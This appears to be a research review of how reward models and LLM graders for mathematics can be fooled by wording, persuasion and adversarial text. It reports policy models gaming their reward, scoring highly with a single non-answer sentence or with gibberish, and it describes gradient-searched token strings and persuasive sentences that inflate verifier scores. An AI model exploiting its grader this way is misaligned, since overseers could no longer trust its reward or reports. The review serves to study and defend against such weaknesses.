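*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for judging what persuasive errors add to a verifier's training. It tested three open PRMs for mathematics, none of which had trained on deliberately persuasive errors. It concluded, more broadly than its experiments support, that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". If that is right, these PRMs already trust polished writing, whereas training on persuasive errors could teach them to distrust it.

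### Which edits moved the scores

Two of the PRMs are Skywork models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the third is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used their scores for the last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score.

The researchers had GPT-4o edit solutions and questions from ProcessBench in eight ways, four that kept the reasoning intact and four intended to break it. GPT-4o then checked the results, and the researchers inspected the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score for the two larger PRMs, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

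| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

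A PRM that scored only the solution's fluency could not have reacted to new numbers in the question, because that edit leaves the solution unchanged. But the PRM could have reacted without following the reasoning, just by detecting that the numbers don't match. In one example, a man's work is 3 miles away in the original question and 8 miles away in the edited one, while the solution still uses 3.

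The small changes after rewording don't show that verifiers ignore fluency. GPT-4o turned "Compute the sum of the first three terms" into "Add the initial three numbers together", which is just as fluent, so a verifier that judged only fluency would also have given similar results. Testing for reliance on fluency would require varying fluency and correctness separately, with clumsy correct solutions and fluent wrong ones.

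The two PRMs reacted very differently to unfounded assumptions, perhaps because they predict different things. In one example, the edit adds a sentence assuming that two numbers are greater than 20. If nothing later depends on the assumption, the chance of reaching the right answer barely changes, so a PRM that estimates this chance should barely lower its score. A PRM that detects the first wrong step should lower it sharply, as the Qwen PRM did on average.

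It is unclear which PRM is better at noticing an unrelated question. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalised the mismatch and that the Qwen PRM mostly missed it, but their averages show a larger drop in score for the Qwen PRM. The averages may also understate how strongly both PRMs react to broken reasoning, because ProcessBench includes wrong solutions, and scores already near zero can't fall much further.

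### Training a model to please the PRM

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The exam has 30 problems, so 3 to 4 per cent is about one problem. The experiment shows that a PRM can give very high scores to work that is almost always wrong. Because the model could solve hardly any of the problems, we can't tell from this experiment how much a PRM would help or harm a more capable model.

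The result for the Qwen PRM isn't evidence that the PRM detects fluency. The model learned to write a single sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. That sentence contains no false step, so a perfect step checker would have passed it too. The reward counted any response without a wrong step as a success. Requiring a final answer would have prevented this exploit.

The Skywork result is more relevant because the model there wrote elaborate but wrong solutions that scored well. To measure how much of the score improvement came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not seen in training. The rewording was meant to leave the mathematics unchanged, so that any drop in score would come from the wording.

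| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

The calculation lacks a control because it leaves out reworded solutions from the untrained model. If rewording lowers any solution's score by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger Skywork PRM, the share due to style falls to 38 per cent. It would fall further if GPT-4o sometimes damaged the mathematics while rewording these harder solutions.

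Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57 per cent of the gain to content, which includes more than the quality of the reasoning. Rewording leaves the number of steps, the amount of notation and the overall plan mostly intact, and any of these could raise a PRM's score. Some of the remaining gain may reflect real progress that accuracy doesn't measure, such as a correct start to a solution that later goes wrong. But with accuracy so low, much of it was probably undeserved. The 43 per cent therefore measures only how much of the gain depended on wording, and the share unrelated to better mathematics could be much larger.

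Gupta and Joshi cite this result as evidence that PRMs in general reward surface form over logic. The result comes from one trained model and the smallest of the three PRMs, and Tiwari and colleagues did not repeat the rewording experiment with the larger Skywork PRM.

### Steady on ordinary text, exploitable under search

Rewording caused a drop of only 0.02 in the first experiment but 0.169 after training. These results are compatible because the first is an average over ordinary solutions, while training selects for whatever scores highest.

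Suppose that when a solution is reworded, the change in its score follows a normal distribution with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures for the larger Skywork PRM. A typical rewording would make almost no difference, but the best of 1,000 would raise the score by about 0.14. This estimate is rough because the 0.05 describes the spread across different solutions, not across many rewordings of one. Still, a PRM can appear insensitive to style in an ordinary test and leave plenty of room for a model to exploit style in training. A model in training can also write solutions unlike any in the test.

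Tiwari and colleagues also searched for weaknesses more directly. They used the PRM's gradients to find the string of tokens that most raised the scores of eight wrong solutions when added to them. They then added the same string to eight solutions to other problems.

| PRM | Average score before | With a 100-token string |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
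| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

Only the smallest PRM was easy to fool in this way. But a failed attack doesn't prove that a verifier is safe. The Qwen PRM resisted the gradient search, yet the model in training quickly found a trivial answer that the PRM gave a perfect score.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between ordinary use and targeted search, for reward models that judge harmlessness and truthfulness. The researchers took pairs that a reward model had ranked correctly, used gradients to find the words that most affected its scores, and had GPT-4o rewrite those words without changing the meaning, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed the ranking in 41 per cent of harmlessness pairs and 63 per cent of truthfulness pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This model is closely related to the 2025 Skywork reward model whose accuracy on RM-Bench barely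 depended on style.

Some reversals are legitimate, since people may reasonably care about tone when they choose between two replies. For example, one rewritten reply to someone who enjoys getting drunk opens with "Wow", and a reader could prefer the gentler original. Wording matters much less when the only question is whether a mathematical solution is right, so these percentages may not carry over to verifiers of mathematics. The percentages do show that a reward model can do well on a fixed test of style and still be vulnerable to rewording chosen to mislead it.

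### What happens without the question

Removing part of a verifier's input is another way to find out what it relies on. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models choose the best of several solutions when parts of their input are hidden or replaced. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests for two combinations of solver and reward model. In the first, the smaller Skywork PRM chooses from 16 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen solver. In the second, an outcome verifier chooses from eight solutions written by a 1-billion-parameter Llama solver.

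| What the reward model read | Qwen solver, Skywork PRM | Llama solver, outcome verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single solution, no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Unrelated question and solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

The outcome verifier improved accuracy by 10.4 points when given both the question and the solutions, and still by 7.4 points when given only the solutions. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and do not really check whether it follows from the problem.

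The verifiers may still use the reasoning. Solutions usually restate the facts they use, so a careful person could also find many mistakes without the question. The $80 coat solution, for example, mentions both percentage changes before claiming that they cancel, so anyone who read only the solution could reject it. But without the question, no one could reject a solution that calculated correctly from an original price of $90 instead of $80.

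Even a perfect verifier would do badly when given an unrelated question, so the lower accuracy need not mean that reward models depend on consistency, as Xu and colleagues interpret it. None of the solutions answers the new question, so a perfect verifier would reject them all and could only choose at random. It would then do about as well as a single solution, as the outcome verifier roughly did. The Skywork PRM kept about half of its small benefit, so it may have partly ignored the question. Its larger version kept almost none.

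The outcome verifier still improved accuracy by 7.8 points when it read only the first half of each solution. It may have detected early mistakes, or it may have learned what the start of a successful solution usually looks like. Hiding text can show which parts of the input a verdict depends on, but not how the verifier uses them.

### Looking inside a verifier

Researchers have also tried to identify the rule from a verifier's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Many concepts overlap in these numbers, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the numbers using a few "features" at a time from a large set. They then look at the text that activates each feature and try to work out what it represents.

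Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, used this method to explain why the Qwen PRM helped ordinary mathematics models but mostly failed to help reasoning models, which write out long exploratory thoughts before they answer. At each step, the PRM chose among five continuations. This raised the accuracy of Mathstral-7B, an ordinary model, from 40 to 54.6 per cent on MATH-500, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, from 74 to 72.8 per cent. They tested three reasoning models on three tests, and eight of the nine results got worse. The ninth rose from 24 to 41.5 per cent, a large exception to their claim that the PRM doesn't help such models.

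They then identified 50 features that were much more active on text from reasoning models than on text from ordinary ones. They judged that 40 of these responded to formatting such as whitespace, special characters and punctuation. The other ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical argument. They took this as direct evidence that the PRM relies on style.

The 80 per cent refers only to the 50 features, out of the autoencoder's 32,768, that Dontsov and colleagues selected because they best distinguished two groups of writers with different formatting habits. It does not measure how much of the PRM's scoring depends on formatting. Even a perfect verifier has to register spaces and punctuation to read, so the same selection would probably find formatting features in it too. Dontsov and colleagues also did not switch the features off to see whether the scores changed.

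*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers studied features that other researchers' methods would label as "reasoning" features because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. Adding a few associated words to ordinary text strongly activated 59 to 94 per cent of these features, depending on the model and data. None of the remaining features that they examined met their criteria for tracking reasoning itself. They tested language models, not verifiers, but the result suggests that this way of selecting features tends to find surface cues, whatever else a model may be doing.

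In another, more informative experiment, Dontsov and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each layer of the PRM to predict its final score from the activations at that layer. With text from reasoning models, the predictions explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in scores from the second layer onwards. With text from ordinary models, they explained almost none of it in the early layers and gradually more in later ones. Early layers have done little processing, so the scores for reasoning models' steps must be closely related to something easy to extract. That doesn't prove that the PRM uses it. An easily detected word such as "wait" might go with a low score because it often follows a real mistake.

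To show that a feature affects the verdict, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the verdict changes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did this by suppressing features that became unusually active after the paper's targeted rewording. For the Skywork model, this restored the correct ranking in 29.5 per cent of the reversed harmlessness pairs, but it also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0 to 81.4 per cent. The suppressed features evidently influence the verdict, but they account for only some of the reversals, and ordinary judgements also depend on them or on others entangled with them.

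The same researchers trained a classifier to detect the misleading rewordings from the features, and it was right 94.6 per cent of the time. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, the classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent. The classifier had apparently learned, in part, to recognise how GPT-4o writes. A verifier can learn the same shortcut when one model supplies all the errors it trains on.

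Comparing answers that differ only in presentation is a fairer way to find style features. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with paired responses, then intervenes on the features it finds without retraining the reward model. *Causal Reward Adjustment* applies sparse autoencoders to PRMs and attributes high scores for wrong solutions mainly to features that distort the scores. Both methods aim to correct the scores, so they need to find some harmful features but don't need to explain fully how the verifier judges.

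### Accepting answers that contain no reasoning

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers with a much easier job, which is to decide whether a model's answer matches the correct answer they are given. For 471 problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's answer with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative text, ranging from stray symbols to instructions aimed at the verifier. They compared generative verifiers, which write some text before their verdict, with discriminative ones, which give only the verdict. The table shows how often several verifiers accepted the six kinds of text that Huang and colleagues highlight.

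| Verifier | Type | Lowest and highest acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Generative | 5.5% to 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Generative | 5.3% to 25.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | Generative | 10.6% to 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 0% to 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | Discriminative | 0% to 1.1% |

Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model a better verifier on ordinary answers but easier to fool with five of the six kinds of text. Its recall, the share of right answers it accepted, rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and its precision rose from 68 to 73 per cent. When the fine-tuned verifier supplied the reward for training another model, that model eventually learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose well above GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers.

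The original DeepSeek model also accepted many bad answers in the fixed test, but the model trained against it did not learn to exploit this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover how. So a fixed test can reveal weaknesses that do not show up in training.

Huang and colleagues conclude that all generative verifiers are highly vulnerable and recommend discriminative ones. They suggest that misleading text can steer what a generative verifier writes before its verdict, whereas a discriminative verifier writes nothing first. Training on xVerify's verdicts also went well, with the reward staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. But Qwen2.5-72B is generative and was almost as hard to fool as xVerify. Both discriminative verifiers they tested come from the xVerify series, so their advantage may come from how the developers trained them. The PRMs that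 Tiwari and colleagues tested also output scores without writing an analysis, and they were still exploited during training. Access to the correct answer may protect xVerify more than its output format does.

Huang and colleagues' results also don't fit the description of verifiers as fluency detectors, because a stray symbol can mislead a verifier without being fluent. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers but unreliable on text unlike them. Adding persuasive errors to the training data might not fix this, since those errors resemble careful solutions and wouldn't train the verifier to reject nonsense.

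## Do verifiers and people learn to distrust confident, persuasive language?

Persuasive errors are usually worded confidently, so a verifier trained on them could learn to mark down any confidently worded answer. How much this training would change a verifier's judgments depends on how it already treats confident wording. Most of the evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, now several generations old. It suggests that verifiers penalise hesitant answers more than they favour emphatic ones.

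### The bias against hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained on people's preferences to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Because the replies contained no answers, the differences must come from the wording. However, a reward model would rarely be given such unfinished text in normal use.

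The reward model's preference data shows the same pattern, but only weakly. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the preferred ones, while emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95 per cent of the rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of the preferred ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters disliked uncertainty but did not particularly like certainty.

Penalising hedges is partly fair, because wording can indicate whether an answer is right. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions with four options, 53 per cent of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32 per cent of the hedged ones. A verifier that can't check the answers should therefore prefer the emphatic ones.

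But confident wording is an unreliable clue to whether an answer is right. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues asked six commercial models 250 trivia questions in various imagined situations, such as an employee answering a boss (*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025). In some cases the models were emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong, and in others they did the reverse. A verifier that learned from one model's answers to trust confident wording could easily misjudge another model's.

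Wording affects a verifier's verdict even when the verifier has the correct answer and doesn't need the clue. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave prompted judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark. GPT-4o had added emphatic or hedged phrases to some answers, and people had checked that they read naturally. The table shows how two judges marked 844 right answers and 156 wrong ones. The last two columns, calculated from the rates in the table, give the judge's sensitivity $d'$ and its criterion $c$, which is lower when the judge is more inclined to reject.

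| Judge | Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 95.0% | 46.8% | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | Emphatic | 90.1% | 61.6% | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hedged | 47.8% | 87.2% | 1.08 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 92.7% | 82.1% | 2.37 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | Emphatic | 91.2% | 83.3% | 2.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | Hedged | 73.7% | 88.6% | 1.84 | −0.29 |

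Emphatic wording made both judges slightly stricter and hardly changed their ability to tell right from wrong. Hedging made them much stricter and less accurate. The smaller judge rejected more than half of the right answers when they sounded unsure, even though it could compare them with the reference. The wording of some hedges may have contributed to this. One answer opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could read as declining to answer. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more answers, both right and wrong, when they were hedged.

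Human judges seemed almost unaffected by how confidently an answer was worded. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent on plain and emphatic answers and 87.0 per cent on hedged ones. These are overall figures for 100 answers of each kind, so a fall in false acceptances could hide a small rise in false rejections, but a collapse like the smaller judge's would have been visible.

The bias also affects comparisons between answers. When the right and wrong answers were both stated plainly, Llama-3-8B chose the right one 77.0 per cent of the time. Hedging only the right answer reduced this to 46.8 per cent, and hedging only the wrong one raised it to 94.1 per cent. More capable judges were generally less affected by hedging. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, stayed between 88.3 and 96.2 per cent under the same changes.

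Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They told reward models that each answer would come with a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached a high or low score to otherwise identical answers. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the high score, whether people had preferred or rejected the answer.

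Most mathematical solutions, right or wrong, simply state one step after another, and in these results verifiers rate that plain style most favorably. A verifier that learned to distrust confidence by marking down unhedged assertions would therefore penalize the ordinary way of writing mathematics.

### Persuasive sentences in wrong solutions

A solution can also include language meant to influence the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked them. The researchers then added sentences that used one of seven persuasion techniques, without changing the mathematics. Fourteen language-model judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

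Some sentences claim that the judge has approved similar reasoning before ("consistency"), that most people agree with the solution ("majority"), or that an expert has validated it ("authority"). Others appeal to the judge's commitment to logic ("identity") or expertise ("flattery"), call for recognition of the effort behind the solution ("reciprocity"), or plead difficult circumstances ("pity").

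The table covers the four judges for which Hwang and colleagues highlight detailed results, giving 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique. They average the change in score over only the combinations where the score rose. The last column averages their individual results over all 24.

| Technique | Combinations where the score rose | Average change where it rose | Average change overall |
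|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Two of the techniques thus hurt the solutions that used them more than they helped. Pity may have failed because it involves admitting weakness. For example, one sentence includes the hedge that the solution "may have certain limitations", and judges penalize hedges.

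Consistency sentences produced the largest single rise, 8.0 per cent, taking GPT-3.5-turbo's average score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. The starting score is arguably the bigger problem, because all the solutions were wrong and this judge was already giving them about four points out of five.

GPT-4o reacted differently from the other three judges. Persuasion lowered its score in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and by 0.7 per cent on average. Claims of majority support lowered it on all six benchmarks, by up to 6.5 per cent. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable. Irrelevant sentences did change every judge's scores, but they usually made GPT-4o more suspicious.

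Pairs of techniques had larger effects than single ones. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by 5.8 to 10.6 per cent, depending on the benchmark. The same judge also compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. Adding consistency sentences to one solution raised its share of wins from 36 to 42 per cent. The other solution's share fell only from 41 to 40.5 per cent, so nearly all the extra wins came from what had been ties. Persuasion apparently matters most when the judge would otherwise rate the two solutions about equally.

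Warnings in the prompt helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade the solution on its quality. This reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to make persuasion more effective, because the judge repeated the persuasive claims in its justification. They tried these prompts with one judge on one benchmark, so other judges might respond better.

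Every solution in the main experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether persuasion made the judges worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones or only more lenient. The lower scores GPT-4o gave are also ambiguous. It may have taken a claim of majority support as a sign that this particular solution needed support, or it may penalise any solution that makes such a claim. Adding the same persuasive sentences to correct solutions would help to tell these explanations apart.

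### What happens when models train only to resist

Hwang and colleagues didn't train judges to ignore persuasion. The clearest evidence on training comes from models that answer questions and then face someone who disagrees. Like verifiers, these models have to decide whether another party's claim is right.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small language models debate trivia questions. At each turn the models wrote several alternative replies, some arguing for an answer and others resisting or accepting what the other model had said. A reply got a point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. The researchers used these scores to pair better replies with worse ones for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

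One version of each model was trained only on resisting wrong answers, another only on accepting right ones, and a third, balanced version on equal amounts of both. In half of the test conversations, the model faced an attempt to talk it out of a right answer. In the other half, it was offered a correction to a wrong one.

| Model | Training | Right when pushed towards a wrong answer | Right when offered a correction | Overall |
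|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

With resist-only training, Mistral-7B gained 39 points on one half of the test and lost 43 on the other. This is almost a textbook case of a shifted threshold, since the model changed its answer less often but got no better at distinguishing when it should. Balanced training gained 28 points and lost only six.

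The larger model did even worse. The resist-only Llama got only 32 per cent overall, while a model that never changed its answer would get 50. This is partly because resist-only training sometimes taught it to refuse to answer at all. In a separate trivia test, its accuracy before anyone challenged it was 44 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the untrained model. The results varied widely between training runs, so the exact figures mean little, but all three models tested became much worse at accepting corrections.

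When an opponent argued for false claims, the untrained Llama adopted them 60.8 per cent of the time. Balanced training reduced this to 22.7 per cent and resist-only training to 15.1 per cent. A test containing only misinformation would therefore have ranked the resist-only model best, even though it had become nearly impossible to correct.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a balanced model change its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used six features of each conversation to predict whether the model would switch, including how confident each side sounded and whether the new answer was right. Their predictions were correct 96 per cent of the time. The predictions were almost as accurate with only two features, the probabilities the model gave to the old and new answers. The other side's apparent confidence made no significant difference.

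This is encouraging, because a model trained on both kinds of persuasion relied on the answer's content instead of its tone. But once the model's own probabilities were taken into account, knowing whether the new answer was right did not significantly improve the prediction. A verifier that judged answers by their plausibility, without checking them, would still accept persuasive errors.

Leng and colleagues applied a similar balance directly to reward models. They continued training existing reward models on good and bad answers, each with a high or a low confidence score attached, using this loss:

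$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{good, high}}-s_{\text{good, low}}\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{bad, low}}-s_{\text{bad, high}}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score, "good" answers are those that people preferred, and "high" and "low" refer to the confidence attached to an answer. The first term trains the model to score good answers higher when the confidence is high, and the second trains it to score bad answers higher when the confidence is low.

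Both terms are needed to keep the reward model from scoring answers by confidence alone. Suppose the model ignores the answer and adds $k$ points whenever the confidence is high. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(k)-\log\sigma(-k)$, which is lowest at $k=0$, where it equals 1.39. Trusting or distrusting confidence in every case therefore doesn't help, and the model has to use the quality of the answer to do better. With only the second term, a model could push the loss towards zero by making $k$ very negative, which means distrusting confidence everywhere. Training only on confident errors would have the same weakness.

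After the retraining, the reward model gave bad answers higher scores when they were stated with low confidence, and it ranked good and bad answers without confidence scores almost as before. When Leng and colleagues used such a model to train Llama3-8B, Llama's stated confidence matched its accuracy better. On one set of grade-school mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.44 points, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

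Leng and colleagues wanted models to receive more reward for admitting doubt about a bad answer, whereas a verifier of correctness should give a wrong solution the same verdict however confident it sounds. Their loss never compares a good answer with a bad one, so it teaches the reward model to use its existing ability to judge quality but doesn't directly improve that ability. Neither they nor Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a verifier on persuasive mathematical errors and then tested it on correct solutions that sound confident.

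### What people learn from confident mistakes and fake news

Zhou and colleagues studied how confident errors affect people's trust. In a trivia game about obscure capital cities, an imaginary AI answered 50 questions, and players chose whether to rely on each answer or look it up. After every round, they learned whether they had chosen well. Each version of the game had 25 players. In one version, the AI was emphatic when right and hesitant when wrong, and after 20 rounds, players relied on 99 per cent of its emphatic answers.

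In another version, five of Marvin's emphatic answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. In the remaining 30 rounds, emphatic answers were again right and hedged ones wrong, but players still made the wrong choice 14 per cent of the time. They relied on about 9 per cent of the hedged answers. If that rate held in the later rounds, and half of the answers there were right, players must have rejected roughly 19 per cent of the emphatic right ones. The five early errors apparently made players trust later emphatic answers less than they should have.

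In the free browser game *Bad News*, players spread misinformation themselves and gain followers by using six techniques, including emotional language, fake accounts and conspiracy theories. The game is based on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument helps people resist stronger forms later. In the game's first evaluation, Roozenbeek and van der Linden found that people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

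Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argued that such a result could reflect general suspicion. They re-analysed data from five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, and used the AUC to measure discrimination. They found that when the true and fake headlines were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination and made people more likely to call any headline false.

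The table gives results for *Bad News*, as summarized in *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). Changes are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Experiment | People | Change in discrimination | Change towards calling headlines false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | about 14,000 | 0.17* | 0.40* |
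| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | 198 | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | 118 | 0.12 | 1.40* |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022, first experiment | 1,216 | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Iyengar, Gupta and Priya, 2023 | 1,002 | 0.45* | 0.15* |

In most of these experiments, suspicion rose much more than discrimination. The game may not have caused all of the rise in suspicion, since the control group in the experiment by Maertens and colleagues also became more suspicious, by 0.55.

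The two significant gains in discrimination may have causes other than learning. In the first evaluation, the true headlines had been so widely reported that people rated them near the top of the scale. General suspicion could lower the ratings of the fake headlines while leaving those of the true ones almost unchanged, which would look like better discrimination. In the study by Iyengar, Gupta and Priya, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier to judge.

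Seabrooke and colleagues tested the second explanation with 150 Indian nationals, half of whom saw the two sets of headlines in reverse order. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, which casts doubt on the game's benefit. Suspicion did not increase significantly, so the study did not confirm the harm either. Each set contained only two true headlines and six fake ones, so individual scores are very coarse. The study also had no control group.

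Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, report four replications in which the game lowered belief in true tweets as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. They warn that results depend on which items people judge. If the false items seem true at first and the true ones already seem doubtful, ratings of the false items can fall further as people grow more suspicious, and the game will appear to work.

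The largest analysis reaches the opposite conclusion. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that inoculation games and videos consistently improve discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that inoculation achieves this "without inducing response bias", meaning without making people more suspicious in general.

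The wider range of studies can't fully explain the disagreement, because Simchon and colleagues report the improvement for games as well. Neither side is neutral, since Van der Linden worked on both the game's first evaluation and the larger analysis, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham wrote the original critique and helped write the later paper reporting a null result. The larger analysis should carry more weight on the average effect, but combining more experiments doesn't remove problems with the headlines themselves, such as true ones that everyone already knows.

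Other forms of inoculation suggest that greater suspicion isn't inevitable. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one inoculation made people slightly better at spotting false statements that favour delaying climate action. It had no comparable effect on their judgements of true statements.

The game *Bad News* may make people more suspicious without making them more discerning because, as Seabrooke and colleagues point out, it teaches players to spot misinformation but gives them little practice at recognising true news. Some features it warns about also appear in reliable reporting. For example, the game presents polarisation as a mark of misinformation, but they cite a study that found highly polarised coverage of Covid-19 in reputable newspapers. A player who learned this lesson perfectly would distrust some accurate articles, much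 as a verifier might distrust a correct solution that is well written.

Feedback on individual judgements may help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises with feedback after the game in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In an experiment with 2,558 people, the game alone increased suspicion by 0.35 standard deviations and did not significantly change discrimination. With the exercises, suspicion rose by 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06. The gain in discrimination is tiny, but the smaller rise in suspicion fits the results for balanced training in models.

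These studies provide only limited evidence about verifiers. A player spends perhaps 20 minutes on a game, while a verifier may train on hundreds of thousands of labelled steps, including many correct ones. More importantly, readers usually can't check a headline from its text alone, so they have to rely on its plausibility, source and style. But the $80 coat solution contains everything needed to find its mistake, so a verifier can learn to check the claim instead of judging how it sounds.

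## Does practice on planted mistakes carry over to natural ones?

A verifier trained to find planted flaws should also find natural ones. Games between generators and verifiers have given some encouraging results. For example, the critic that Chen and colleagues trained against a sneaky generator became more accurate on natural errors from other models. But most natural errors are not especially persuasive, and developers hope that training on persuasive errors will help verifiers catch the natural ones that are. Researchers have tested related kinds of transfer on code, questions about short passages and geometry problems.

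### Critics trained on bugs planted in code

The closest experiment comes from OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model based on GPT-4 to write comments pointing out problems in code. They called it CriticGPT and collected most of its training data as follows:

1. A contractor took code that ChatGPT had written and edited subtle bugs into it.
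2. The contractor described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. They ran a critic model on the edited code, aiming for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.
4. They rated several critiques of the code, partly on whether each one mentioned the planted bug.

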